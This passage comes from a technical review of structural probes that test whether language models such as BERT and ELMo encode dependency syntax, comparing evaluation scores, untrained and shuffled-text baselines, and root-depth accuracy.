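Reviewers of the 2019 paper suggested simply probing for which word governs which, as a parser does. Hewitt and Manning replied that they wanted to test whether the vector space as a whole encodes the position of every word relative to every other. A parser-like probe could succeed without placing unconnected words at suitable distances, so it would not test this.

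*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* also suggests that distances could explain subject-verb agreement simply, if the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any nouns between them. In its example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *was* is one edge from *chef* and four from *store*. A model with such distances could find the subject just by comparing them.

The post tests this on the larger BERT with four sentences that have progressively more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The recovered trees contain mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together in all four. The distances that matter for agreement are thus right even where edges are wrong, which supports using a score that measures more than edges. These sentences are only an illustration, and the post leaves a systematic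 study to later work. It also notes that BERT's input includes the correct verb form. Replacing the singular verb with a plural one gave largely the same results, which suggests that BERT wasn't merely matching the verb to a noun of the same number.

### The same map trained as a parser

Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that the two scores can rank the same two probes in opposite orders. They trained B with the parsing loss described in the previous section, which is the loss used by the structured perceptron, an older method for training parsers. They call the result a parser, although it has the same number of parameters as the structural probe.

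They used Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. They excluded one-word sentences and those longer than 50 words, and took at most 12,000 sentences from each language, split 8:1:1 into training, development and test data. For each probe and language, they searched separately for the rank of B, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of numbers randomly blanked out during training) that gave the lowest loss on the development data. The structural probe's worse results therefore were not caused by using settings that suited the other probe.

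| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| UUAS | Parser higher in 7 of 9 languages, by 11.1 points in English |
| DSpr | Structural probe higher in all 9 languages |
| DSpr, recomputed from the recovered trees | Average difference 0.0006, in the parser's favour |

The two losses explain the reversal. The structural probe's loss reaches zero only if B reproduces every distance, which also puts the distances in the right order. The perceptron loss only requires B to separate "near" pairs from "far" ones, as in the example with distances 1 and 5. Once the tree is right, it doesn't require B to place a pair eight edges apart further away than a pair three edges apart.

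Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this explanation with the third score. They built a minimum spanning tree from each table of predicted distances, replaced each prediction with the number of edges between the two words in that tree, and computed DSpr from the new distances. The distances of 1 and 5 would become the exact gold distances, and the correlation would rise from 0.88 to 1. In the experiment, the structural probe's lead disappeared. The change was greatest in Arabic and Japanese, where the parser had done particularly badly on the ordinary DSpr. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suspect that this was because sentences in those two treebanks are longer on average. That would fit the explanation, since the share of word pairs without an edge grows with sentence length, and the parser's loss does not determine the order of those pairs.

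The parser's advantage in edges also disappeared, which is more puzzling, because trees with many more correct edges might be expected to give clearly better distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say that the parser's errors become pronounced when distances are measured along its trees. The two faulty example trees show how this can happen, since one wrong edge may lower the correlation by 0.04 or 0.40 depending on where it is. The parser may make fewer but more damaging mistakes. The published averages can't confirm that, because they don't show which edges each probe missed.

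One reviewer objected that the perceptron loss builds the requirement of a tree into training, so one can no longer tell whether the probe discovered trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, only converted into tables of distances. Their answer seems right about the training data, but success would still mean something different for the two probes, because the perceptron can succeed without reproducing the distances that Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is about.

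### A probe whose distances level off

A similar split appears in the work of White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, although they set out to ask whether BERT encodes syntax in a non-linear way. In their most successful probe, the squared distance ||B(h_i − h_j)||² is only an intermediate step. The predicted distance is

2 − 2 exp( −||B(h_i − h_j)||² / 2σ² ),

which starts at 0, rises with the squared distance and levels off just below 2. The constant σ determines how soon it does so. The formula comes from a standard tool in machine learning, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. White and colleagues compared this probe with the linear one on multilingual BERT in six languages:

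| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

UUAS rose significantly in every language, while DSpr fell in English, Finnish and Korean. White and colleagues suggest that DSpr fell because predicted distances cannot exceed 2, although gold distances go well beyond it, and because the training signal shrinks to zero as the distance between two words grows, so training mainly fits the probe to nearby words.

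The ceiling of 2 lowers DSpr through its effect on the training loss. The ceiling alone would not lower DSpr, because distances between 1.8 and 1.9 can be ordered as well as distances between 3 and 10. But whether a pair is 3 or 10 edges apart, the loss falls as the prediction approaches 2, so training does little to keep the two predictions distinct. The probe learns something close to "near" and "far", much as the perceptron does.

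These scores don't establish White and colleagues' conclusion that at least part of BERT's syntactic information is encoded non-linearly. The RBF formula increases with squared distance, so for a given B it doesn't change the order of the distances, the spanning tree or either score. A linear probe that used the B from the RBF training would get exactly the same UUAS and DSpr. The kernel affects the scores only by changing which B the training finds, so the result has the same source as the parser's gain in UUAS.

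### Which score to prefer

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, pending further work. They see no reason in principle to prefer DSpr, and they hold that anyone who proposes a new metric must justify it. UUAS is well established in parsing research, so its behaviour is better understood. They also think their third result suggests that getting distances from a good tree may be easier than getting a good tree from distances.

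DSpr suits Hewitt and Manning's claim because that claim is about all distances. A probe that only separates near from far could get a perfect UUAS without supporting it. UUAS more directly tests the more modest claim that a linear map can recover the tree. The third score can't be used to distinguish between the two claims, because it discards the predicted distances and keeps only the tree.

A probe can also score higher on either metric because its training loss is closer to what that metric measures. Hall Maudslay and colleagues find it unsurprising that a probe trained on trees does better on edges and a probe trained on distances does better on distances. Comparing two language models is safer when their probes are trained with the same loss. Even then, the two metrics can rank close results differently. In Hewitt and Manning's results for the larger BERT, layer 15 has a higher UUAS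 than layer 16 (82.5 against 81.7) but a lower DSpr (0.86 against 0.87).

Papers differ in whether they report the Spearman correlation (DSpr), UUAS or both. *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT* (2022), which probes models trained on images as well as text, uses DSpr as its main score. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) scores unlabelled trees by UUAS. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) reports both for 11 languages, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports both for 13 models. Each of those models has a peak DSpr between 0.65 and 0.76.

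## Baselines that have learned no syntax

Hewitt and Manning obtained a DSpr of 0.73 and a UUAS of 59.8 percent on the Penn Treebank from a recurrent network with random weights. The DSpr is within the range just given for 13 trained language models on the English Web Treebank, and the UUAS is within those models' range of 56 to 67 percent. So one can't interpret either score without knowing what a method that has learned no syntax gets on the same sentences. The comparison doesn't show that the trained models are no better than random weights, because the treebanks differ.

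Hewitt and Manning's results on the Penn Treebank test set were:

| Source of the distances | Information available | UUAS (%) | DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | word order | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Non-contextual ELMo embeddings | word identity | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with weights that halve per word of distance | both | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent network | both | 59.8 | 0.73 |
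| Trained ELMo, first layer | both, plus training on text | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | both, plus training on text | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The chain needs no probe. Every other row uses vectors with 1,024 entries and the same gold trees, so anything B can learn from the gold trees alone should also show up in the baselines' scores.

### The linear chain

The linear chain links each word only to its neighbours, so its UUAS equals the share of gold edges that join neighbouring words, about half in the Penn Treebank. Many English relations are almost always short. In Vigneaux and colleagues' counts, at least nine in ten possessive markers and verb particles (such as *up* in "give up") are next to their heads, and at least nine in ten adjectives and auxiliaries are within two positions of theirs.

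Researchers used this baseline long before anyone probed a language model. Unsupervised parsing tries to learn trees from text without gold trees, and a system should at least beat the rule of joining neighbours. *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) made that comparison on sentences of up to ten words, where the rule rivalled early systems. Such short sentences are easy, since even a random tree has an expected UUAS of 20 percent on ten words.

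The chain's score depends on the treebank and the annotation scheme. On the example sentence, switching to Universal Dependencies lowered it from 67 to 50 percent. It would also fall in a language that puts more words between heads and their dependents. Anyone who reports a UUAS on a new treebank should therefore recompute the chain's score, which requires only the gold trees.

### Words without their order

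Hewitt and Manning took their non-contextual embeddings from the input layer of ELMo, which computes each word's vector from its characters. They reasoned that a probe should be completely unable to find trees in these vectors, because the vectors don't even encode a word's position in the sentence.

Word identity alone gives a UUAS of 26.8 percent, which is far below the chain's but almost three times chance. The Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences have 800,466 scored edges, or about 20 each, and a random tree recovers just under two edges per sentence, so chance is a little under 10 percent.

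With these vectors, the predicted distance between two words depends only on which words they are. The predicted distance between *keys* and *rusty* is the same in every sentence that contains both, and shuffling a sentence does not change its recovered tree. Training can only move the predicted distance for each pair towards that pair's typical distance. For *the* and *cabinet*, the typical distance is well above 1, because in a sentence with several nouns, *the* usually belongs to another noun.

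The probe can still learn which words tend to be central. Main verbs are often at or near the root, so they are only a few edges from most other words, while determiners are usually at the ends of branches. A probe that puts verbs in the middle and determiners at the edge will order many distances correctly without identifying any particular attachment. This probably explains much of the DSpr of 0.44, which is well above what random distances would score (0, or about 0.15 if the score includes each word's distance to itself). Such a probe would also recover some edges, since many words attach to a verb.

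Repeated words lower the score further. Two occurrences of the same word have the same vector, so their predicted distance is zero whatever B is, and the minimum spanning tree always joins them. In the example, it links the two occurrences of *the* (ignoring capitalisation), which no gold tree would do, so it can recover at most five of the six gold edges. A 24-word newspaper sentence in Hewitt and Manning's appendix has three occurrences of *the* and two each of *assets* and *sold*, so links between copies of the same word take up four of the tree's 23 edges, and the UUAS can be at most 83 percent.

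This loss comes from the form of the probe. A parser given the same vectors in the right order could use that order to tell the copies apart. The score of 26.8 percent is therefore what a distance-based linear probe can get from word identity, and a different kind of probe could get more from the same words.

### Averaging each word with its neighbours

The third baseline adds context by a fixed rule. Hewitt and Manning replace each word's vector with a weighted average of all the non-contextual embeddings in the sentence. A word at linear distance d gets the weight 1/2^d, so the word itself has weight 1, each neighbour has weight 1/2, and the next words out have weight 1/4. In the middle of a long sentence the weights add up to nearly 3, so the word's own embedding makes up about a third of the average and its two neighbours together make up another third.

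Nobody trained this averaging, but it writes word order into the vectors, because the averages for two nearby words draw on almost the same embeddings. One can work out how strong the effect is by supposing that every word has a random vector unrelated to all the others. For two words k positions apart in a long sentence, the expected squared distance between their averages, as a share of its maximum, is then

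1 − (1 + 3k/5) / 2^k.

The distance is 0.20 for neighbours, 0.45 for words two positions apart, 0.65 for three and 0.88 for five, and it keeps growing with every further word before it levels off. Because neighbours are closest, a minimum spanning tree built from these distances would be close to the linear chain, even though the word vectors are meaningless and no probe matrix B has been trained.

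Averaging also gives the copies of a repeated word different vectors. In the example, one *the* is now mixed with *keys* and the other with *to* and *cabinet*.

The averaged vectors score 51.7 percent, almost twice as much as the embeddings they are made from but only 2.8 points more than the chain. DSpr shows the same pattern, at 0.61 for the averaged vectors, 0.44 for the embeddings and 0.58 for the chain. Word identity adds little once word order is available in this form. This may be because averaging puts the embeddings of a word and its neighbours into the same directions of the space. A vector with a strong component of *the* could belong to *the* itself, the word before it or the word after it.

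### An untrained recurrent network

Hewitt and Manning's best baseline passes the non-contextual embeddings through a bidirectional LSTM with random weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network that, at each word, keeps part of its memory and adds something computed from the new word. "Bidirectional" means that one LSTM reads left to right, another reads right to left, and each word's vector combines their results. ELMo uses the same kind of layer, so this baseline has ELMo's capacity, but its LSTM weights are untrained.

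An LSTM with random weights still encodes word order. At each new word, it keeps a share of its memory set by a function that returns one half when its input is zero. Small random weights keep that input near zero, so the trace of an earlier word roughly halves with each new word. This resembles the averaging rule of the previous baseline, and it places neighbouring words close together for the same reason.

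The network's UUAS of 59.8 percent is nonetheless 8 points higher than that of the symmetrical average. Unlike the average, the network stores information about the words before a given word separately from information about the words after it, so a probe may be able to use facts such as "the word before this one is a determiner". This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Hewitt and Manning found when they inspected the trees, which improved on the chain mostly by departing from it in simple ways.

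In the example, the chain wrongly links *to* with the following *the*. A probe that had learned to skip a determiner after a preposition would link *to* with *cabinet*, raising the score from four correct edges out of six to five. Objects of prepositions make up 11 percent of the scored edges in the Penn Treebank test set. The chain already gets many of these right because the object directly follows the preposition, but a few local rules of this kind could plausibly produce a good part of the 10.9-point gap between the chain and the random network.

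The random network must recover some longer edges. Edges between neighbouring words make up 48.9 percent of gold edges, so even if the network recovered all of them, it would need about 21 percent of the longer edges to score 59.8. By the same calculation, trained ELMo recovers at least 55 percent of the longer edges, and the larger BERT at least 66 percent. The true shares are probably higher, because each method is likely to miss some edges between neighbours.

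Hewitt and Manning call this untrained network a "surprisingly strong" baseline and cite earlier work that found the same. Non-contextual embeddings do worse than the chain on both scores, so the network's strength comes from adding context, even though it mixes that context in at random.

They also conclude that their probe cannot simply "learn to parse" from any informative representation, since neither the embeddings nor their averages do substantially better than the chain. That seems right for those two baselines, but it is less clear for the random network, where the probe used random context to score 10.9 points above the chain. The abstract's claim that the right transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines" is therefore better read as describing a difference of degree. On DSpr, the random network (0.73) is closer to trained ELMo (0.83) than to the chain (0.58).

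The comparison is also cleaner for ELMo than for BERT, because all the embedding baselines are built from ELMo's word vectors and the random network copies ELMo's architecture. Hewitt and Manning report no results for an untrained BERT.

### Untrained transformers

*Untrained* can refer to different baselines. The random LSTM received word vectors from ELMo's input layer, which was trained on a large amount of text, so words with similar uses probably had similar vectors before the random layer mixed them. In a randomly initialised language model, the word vectors are random too, so a probe has to learn about each word separately from the treebank.

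An untrained transformer also mixes context differently from a recurrent network. Each word's vector takes in a weighted average of the other words' vectors, with weights that the network computes from the vectors. When the network's parameters are small and random, these weights are nearly equal, so a word draws on distant words about as much as on its neighbours. This averaging therefore does not encode word order in the vectors as recurrence does. A transformer gets position information from a separate signal, which the probe may or may not be able to use.

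*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* includes a baseline of this kind. The paper introduces the Polar Probe, a linear map trained so that the distance between two words shows whether they share an edge, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of relation. For instance, all subject edges should point the same way, at right angles to all determiner edges. The models were BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

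The baseline scores in the paper's text are for relations, not edges. Each is an area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that two edges with the same relation point in more similar directions than two edges with different relations, so chance is 50 percent. These scores cannot be compared with a UUAS.

| Vectors and map | AUC for the type of relation (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained model, Polar Probe | 95 |
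| Trained model, no probe | 80 |
| Trained model, structural probe | 74 |
| Randomly initialised model, Polar Probe | 50 |

The randomly initialised model scores at chance, and the paper infers that a linear probe needs a rich underlying space and can't learn to sort the relations by itself. This result is useful because B is as free to fit the gold labels here as it is with a trained model. It is also a little surprising, because even in a random model *the* has the same starting vector in every sentence, which might be enough for a probe to pick out determiner edges. Later layers may have obscured the words' identities, or the probe's training may have failed to find them. Either way, this baseline is much easier to beat than Hewitt and Manning's random LSTM. A paper that reports only a fully random transformer has not ruled out that trained word vectors plus random context would do nearly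 as well as its model.

### Raw activations and noisy positions

In the table above, the trained model scores 80 percent without a probe, higher than with the structural probe. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* suggests that this is because words of the same part of speech lie close together. If determiners form one cluster and nouns another, the direction from a determiner to a noun is always roughly the same, whether or not the two words share an edge. The structural probe is not trained to preserve directions, and its map apparently loses some of this regularity.

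Unlike random weights, raw activations come from a fully trained model and may well contain syntax, so they are not strictly a baseline without syntax. They show how much of a score depends on the structural probe's matrix B. For distances, the calculation is ||h_i − h_j||², which is the probe's formula without B.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) used raw activations as the main baseline for the edges that probes recover from the same three models. It reported that both the structural probe and the Polar Probe recover edges far more accurately overall than raw activations do, but that this advantage disappears in two cases.

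Raw activations are about as accurate as a trained probe in two cases. The first is the deepest edges in ordinary text, where the head is ten edges below the root. The second is the edge between the innermost subject and its verb in artificial sentences with one clause inside another, such as *fox* and *chases* in "The cat that the fox chases moves". Diego-Simón and colleagues found that raw activations did as well as both probes on this edge, and attributed the result to the two words being adjacent. A trained model's vectors for adjacent words are apparently already close, without any help from a treebank. A probe may therefore recover such an edge because the vectors of adjacent words are close, as they are in the random LSTM.

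They also define two baselines that involve no language model. The first assigns a random number to every pair of words as its distance. All pairs are then equally likely to end up in the spanning tree, so this gives the chance level already described. The second uses linear distance plus random noise:

predicted distance = |i − j| + ε_ij

Without noise, the spanning tree is the linear chain. The chain recovers every edge between neighbours and no others, so it is a crude baseline for studying edges of different lengths. Noise replaces some short edges with longer ones, but only if it is large enough. If the noise only ranges from 0 to 1, a pair of neighbours can never come out further apart than a pair two positions apart, and the tree remains the chain. Diego-Simón and colleagues do not specify the noise distribution, so it is unclear from the definition how far their baseline departs from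 the chain. They report that the probes perform far better than this baseline.

### A model trained on shuffled sentences

The baselines so far lack either training or context. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) gave a model both but removed normal word order from its initial training text. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none kept its place. The model could learn which words occur together in a sentence, but hardly anything about their arrangement. After further training on ordinary language tasks with normal word order, it was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than a RoBERTa initially trained on unshuffled text.

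Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on this shuffled model, using the Penn Treebank. The shuffled model's best UUAS on the development set was 9.3 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the smaller BERT. Its lowest score across the input embeddings and all 12 layers was 8.4 percent. They conclude that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth.

That conclusion follows from the scores, but they are lower than a lack of word-order information can easily explain. They are at chance, a little under 10 percent on this treebank. Hewitt and Manning's non-contextual embeddings also lack word order, yet they reach 26.8 percent with the same type of probe. The shuffled model's input embeddings also contain each word's identity, as any language model's do, so a probe should be able to learn from them at least that some kinds of word are more central than others.

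The shuffled model's detailed results also look like chance. A random tree is equally likely to join any two words in a sentence, and the shuffled model's score is nearly the same at every linear distance. Fixed expressions such as "up to", which BERT recovers very well, are among the shuffled model's worst relations, and Vigneaux and colleagues attribute this to the loss of word order. But the development set has only 51 such edges. At a chance level of 9 percent, about five would be correct, and anything from one to nine would be unremarkable.

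Sinha and colleagues had probed the same kind of model on the same treebank in 2021, with very different results. Their probe works more like a parser, scoring every possible head for every word with either a linear map or a small neural network. They tried 50 random settings for each and repeated everything with three separately trained models. They also tested a full parser and the models' own ability to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences from Linzen and colleagues, where guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

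| RoBERTa trained on | UAS, linear | UAS, small network | UAS, full parser | Verb number correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 66.5 | 87.0 | 95.4 | 91.2 |
| Sentences shuffled, runs of four words kept together | 66.5 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 66.9 |
| Sentences shuffled, pairs of words kept together | 64.7 | 84.7 | 95.7 | 61.3 |
| Sentences shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 79.4 | 95.9 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 57.3 | 80.1 | 95.8 | 65.4 |

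The model in the last row is the most telling baseline because its training text consisted of words drawn at random from the corpus, so it could not even learn which words occur together. It still scores 57 and 80 UAS, about as well as the model trained on shuffled sentences. These scores must come from word identity and position in the test sentence, combined with what the probe learns from the gold trees. A parser-style probe with a small network would therefore score about 80 on a model that has learned nothing about sentences.

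Keeping pairs of neighbouring words together during the shuffling closes most of the gap to normal text, and keeping runs of four together closes it completely for the linear probe. On the verb test, however, the model trained on runs of four chooses the right verb form in 67 percent of cases, against 91 percent for normal training. The linear probe therefore gives the same score to two models even though one is much worse at agreement. Sinha and colleagues also conclude that tests without a trained probe reveal failures of syntax that trained probes miss.

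With the full parser, every model scores between 95 and 96. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a parser this strong does most of the learning itself. It has its own recurrent layers and reduces each RoBERTa vector to 100 numbers before using it. They add that the parser's published results hardly change without BERT.

Sinha and colleagues shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, so sentences of equal length may have been rearranged in the same way. The shuffled model could in principle have learned to undo this, which might have helped it. To check, they trained another model using different seeds for different parts of the corpus. They found little difference on most language tasks, but did not repeat the probing with this model.

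### What could explain the gap

On the Penn Treebank, Sinha and colleagues get at least 57 percent from a model trained on shuffled sentences, while Vigneaux and colleagues get 9 percent. The choice of score does not explain the difference, because UAS is the stricter of the two and should make the 2021 results lower.

The type of probe must account for some of it. A parser-style probe takes the two words' vectors separately, so it can learn that a determiner usually attaches to a noun shortly after it, as long as the vectors encode word identity and position in some form. The structural probe receives only the difference between the two vectors and has to convert it to a distance using one function for all pairs. But Hewitt and Manning's non-contextual embeddings scored 26.8 percent under the same limitation.

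When word order carries no information, the best way to guess a missing word is from all the other words in the sentence. The shuffled model's later layers might therefore also give all the words of a sentence similar vectors, dominated by what the sentence is about. That would make the structural probe's task harder in those layers, but it can't explain why the input embeddings do no better.

The remaining possibility is a technical fault, which would fit the numbers well but is unconfirmed. If the step that matches word pieces to the treebank's words went wrong for this one model, the probe would have received other words' vectors and produced random trees. The probe could also have failed to train properly. Vigneaux and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, trained one probe for each set of vectors, and say that they did not test how stable the results are. Since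 all 13 sets of vectors come out near chance, a shared cause is more likely than 13 unlucky runs.

Vigneaux and colleagues compare the shuffled model with BERT, which differs from it in training text and procedure as well as in word order. A better control would be a RoBERTa trained in the same way as the shuffled model but on normal text, which is among the models Sinha and colleagues released. If the same code gave structural probe scores of around 80 percent on that model and 9 on the shuffled one, a fault in the code would be much less likely. If both scores were near 9, the fault would be in the code.

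Until someone runs that comparison, 9.3 percent is a poor baseline for structural probes, since almost any set of word vectors should beat it. The result also supports Vigneaux and colleagues' wider argument less than they suggest. They found that a probe's accuracy on a relation falls as the typical distance between the two related words grows. The shuffled model doesn't show this pattern, which they take as evidence that neither the treebank nor their scoring method creates it. But any trees at chance level would lack the pattern, whatever made them random. The untrained LSTM would be a more informative control, because it recovers well over half of the edges without having learned any syntax.

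## Root accuracy and word depth

Hewitt and Manning's second probe predicts each word's depth in the syntax tree. This lets them test whether a probe can identify the root, the word at the top of the tree, which UUAS and DSpr don't test. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth, ignoring punctuation, is the gold root. Norm Spearman (NSpr) is the rank correlation between the predicted and gold depths of a sentence's words. Hewitt and Manning average it by sentence length, as they do with DSpr, but each sentence contributes one correlation instead of one per word.

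### Both scores on the example

Two crude rules can assign depths to the words in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" without a probe. The first increases depth from left to right. The second assigns depth by word class alone, with verbs at 0, nouns at 1, prepositions and adjectives at 2, and determiners at 3.

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | rusty | Predicted root | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
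| Gold depth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Left to right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | The | −0.33 |
| By word class | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | are | 0.42 |

Both rules miss the root, *rusty*, so their root accuracy on this sentence is 0. But the word-class rule orders the words fairly well without any information about the tree.

A wrong root hardly lowers NSpr in a longer sentence. If a probe orders a sentence's 20 words correctly but swaps the root with the next word down, NSpr typically falls by less than 0.01, while root accuracy for that sentence falls from 100 percent to 0.

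NSpr also has a ceiling below 1 for most sentences, because a probe almost never predicts exactly the same depth for words that are equally deep. The ceiling is 0.98 for the example sentence and only 0.71 for "She gave him books yesterday", in which four words have the same depth.

### Chance and the 2019 results

A random guess finds the root of an n-word sentence with probability 1/n, or 14 percent for seven words. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Arias (2025) prove in *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* that the chance level for a whole test set is the average of 1/n over its sentences. Short sentences raise this average above 1 divided by the average length. With one sentence of 5 words and one of 45, for example, chance is 11 percent rather than 4 percent. Penn Treebank sentences average about 21 words without punctuation, so chance there is at least about 5 percent.

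Hewitt and Manning's depth results on the Penn Treebank test set were:

| Source of the depths | Root accuracy (%) | NSpr |
|---|---|---|
| Linear order | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Non-contextual ELMo embeddings | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, averaged with neighbours | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, through an untrained recurrent network | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| Trained ELMo, first layer | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
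| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The linear-order baseline does worse than chance at finding the root, because it always picks the first word and English sentences rarely begin with their root. Its NSpr is still positive, since later words in English tend to be deeper.

Non-contextual embeddings come closer to trained ELMo on the two depth scores than on the two distance scores. They reach 63 percent of ELMo's root accuracy and 64 percent of its NSpr, compared with 35 percent of its UUAS and 53 percent of its DSpr.

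### The verb shortcut

Unlike distance, which is defined for a pair of words, depth is defined for a single word, so a probe on non-contextual embeddings can learn a typical depth for each word and use it to rank the words of a new sentence. This works well for finding roots because they are mostly of one kind. *Non-Projective Dependency Parsing via Latent Heads Representation (LHR)* (2018) describes the root as usually the main finite verb, meaning a verb with tense, such as *chased* in "The dog chased the cat". A probe that gives verbs small norms will find that root, and if it also places nouns above determiners, it will get the sentence's whole depth order right without having encoded a tree.

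Averaging each word with its neighbours does not improve either score. The average mixes some of the verb's vector into the words beside it, which may blur the most important distinction, between the verb and those words. Still, it is odd that two separately trained probes have identical printed values for both scores, since a difference of only two or three sentences would change root accuracy by 0.1 points. The match may be a coincidence or an error in the table.

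The untrained network adds 10 points. It gives the probe access to word order, so the probe may learn, for example, that a verb soon after *that* or *when* is rarely the root. Training the network on text adds another 22 points, which word identity and random context can't explain.

A result from Kulmizev and colleagues fits the shortcut. Their probes recovered UD trees better overall but were slightly better at finding the root under SUD, where the root is often an auxiliary or a form of *be*. These words are few and very frequent, so a probe can recognise them easily.

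*On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) tracks both depth scores while BERT trains on other tasks. Training on part-of-speech tagging lowers root accuracy slightly less than it lowers NSpr. The paper suggests that information about the root may help the model tag ambiguous words. An equally possible explanation is that tagging preserves the difference between verbs and other words, which is enough to find many roots.

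Depth also takes up very little of the vector space. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) splits the probe's matrix into a rotation and a set of weights, one for each rotated dimension, and penalises the weights so that most fall to zero. On the larger BERT and the English Web Treebank, a single dimension was enough for a depth correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.86 without the penalty. The distance probe kept 14 dimensions under the same penalty, and its correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A single number per word therefore orders the words of a sentence by depth nearly as well as the full probe. Word class probably accounts for part of that number, though the non-contextual embeddings' NSpr of 0.56 suggests it doesn't account for all of it.

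Depth seems easier to recover than distance outside syntax too. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for hierarchical structure in language models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the best depth probe reached a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the best distance probe. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) also treats finding the root as easier than the structural probe's task, and uses it as a test of "low-order" syntax.

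### Sentences where the shortcut fails

The shortcut can't work when a sentence has several verbs and only the structure determines which one is the root. The four sentences below contain the same six words (ignoring capitalisation). A probe on non-contextual embeddings must give each word the same depth in all four, so it always picks the same root. The table shows the case where it picks *failed*.

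| Sentence | Gold root | Word identity alone | First verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank failed when depositors sued | failed | right | right |
| Depositors sued when the bank failed | sued | wrong | right |
| When depositors sued, the bank failed | failed | right | wrong |
| When the bank failed, depositors sued | sued | wrong | wrong |

Choosing the first verb also gets two of the four right, because it fails whenever the subordinate clause comes first. It also fails when a relative clause modifies the subject. In "The report that the auditors wrote surprised the board", the first verb is *wrote*, but the root is *surprised*. To get all of these right, a probe needs vectors that encode which clause is subordinate.

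Copular sentences such as the example are a different test because their root is a word other than a verb, such as the adjective *rusty* or the noun *lawyer* in "The winner is a lawyer". Word identity doesn't help much here either. *Rusty* has depth 0 in the example but depth 2 in "The rusty keys are missing", where it depends on *keys*, which depends on *missing*.

Root accuracy on such sentences alone would be a better test of structure than overall root accuracy. The larger BERT misses the root in about one sentence in ten, and the published average doesn't show whether those misses are concentrated in these sentences.

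### A fairer baseline

Linear order is a strong baseline for UUAS, but it is too weak for root accuracy, where it scores below chance. The larger BERT's 87-point lead over it on root accuracy therefore means very little.

A rule based on parts of speech would be a fairer comparison. The obvious candidate is to pick the first finite verb, with two adjustments for Stanford Dependencies and UD. If that verb is an auxiliary, the rule should instead pick the main verb (*chased* in "has chased"), and if it is a copula, the description that follows (*rusty* in the example).

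Parsers already use rules of this kind. When the parser in *A non-projective greedy dependency parser with bidirectional LSTMs* (2017) predicts several roots, it keeps the first verb among them. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) reports on parsers that learn without gold trees. Allowing a noun to be the root only if the sentence has no verb raised their average accuracy from 49.2 to 56.7 percent, a larger gain than any of the paper's structural constraints gave.

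The closest published figure for root accuracy comes from *Parsing Universal Dependencies without training* (Martínez Alonso, Agić and colleagues, 2017). Its parser has no trained parameters and uses only the words' parts of speech and order. It orders the words with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a word higher when many others could depend on it, and gives five times the usual starting weight to the first verb, or to the first content word if there is no verb. Its root accuracy averages about 69 percent over 32 languages, ranging from 26 percent in Arabic and Tamil to 93 percent in Estonian. Without Arabic and Tamil, the average would be about 72 percent.

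That is higher than the 64.4 percent for Hewitt and Manning's best baseline, but the treebanks and languages differ, and the parser is given each word's part of speech. The figure also reflects PageRank, which can override the rule. The rule gets the example wrong, picking *are* if the tags count the copula as a verb and *keys* if they don't.

Hewitt and Manning report no such rule for the Penn Treebank. Computing its accuracy would require only the tags and the gold trees. If it scored around 70 percent there, the trained models would still lead by about 20 points, instead of 87.

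### One judgement per sentence

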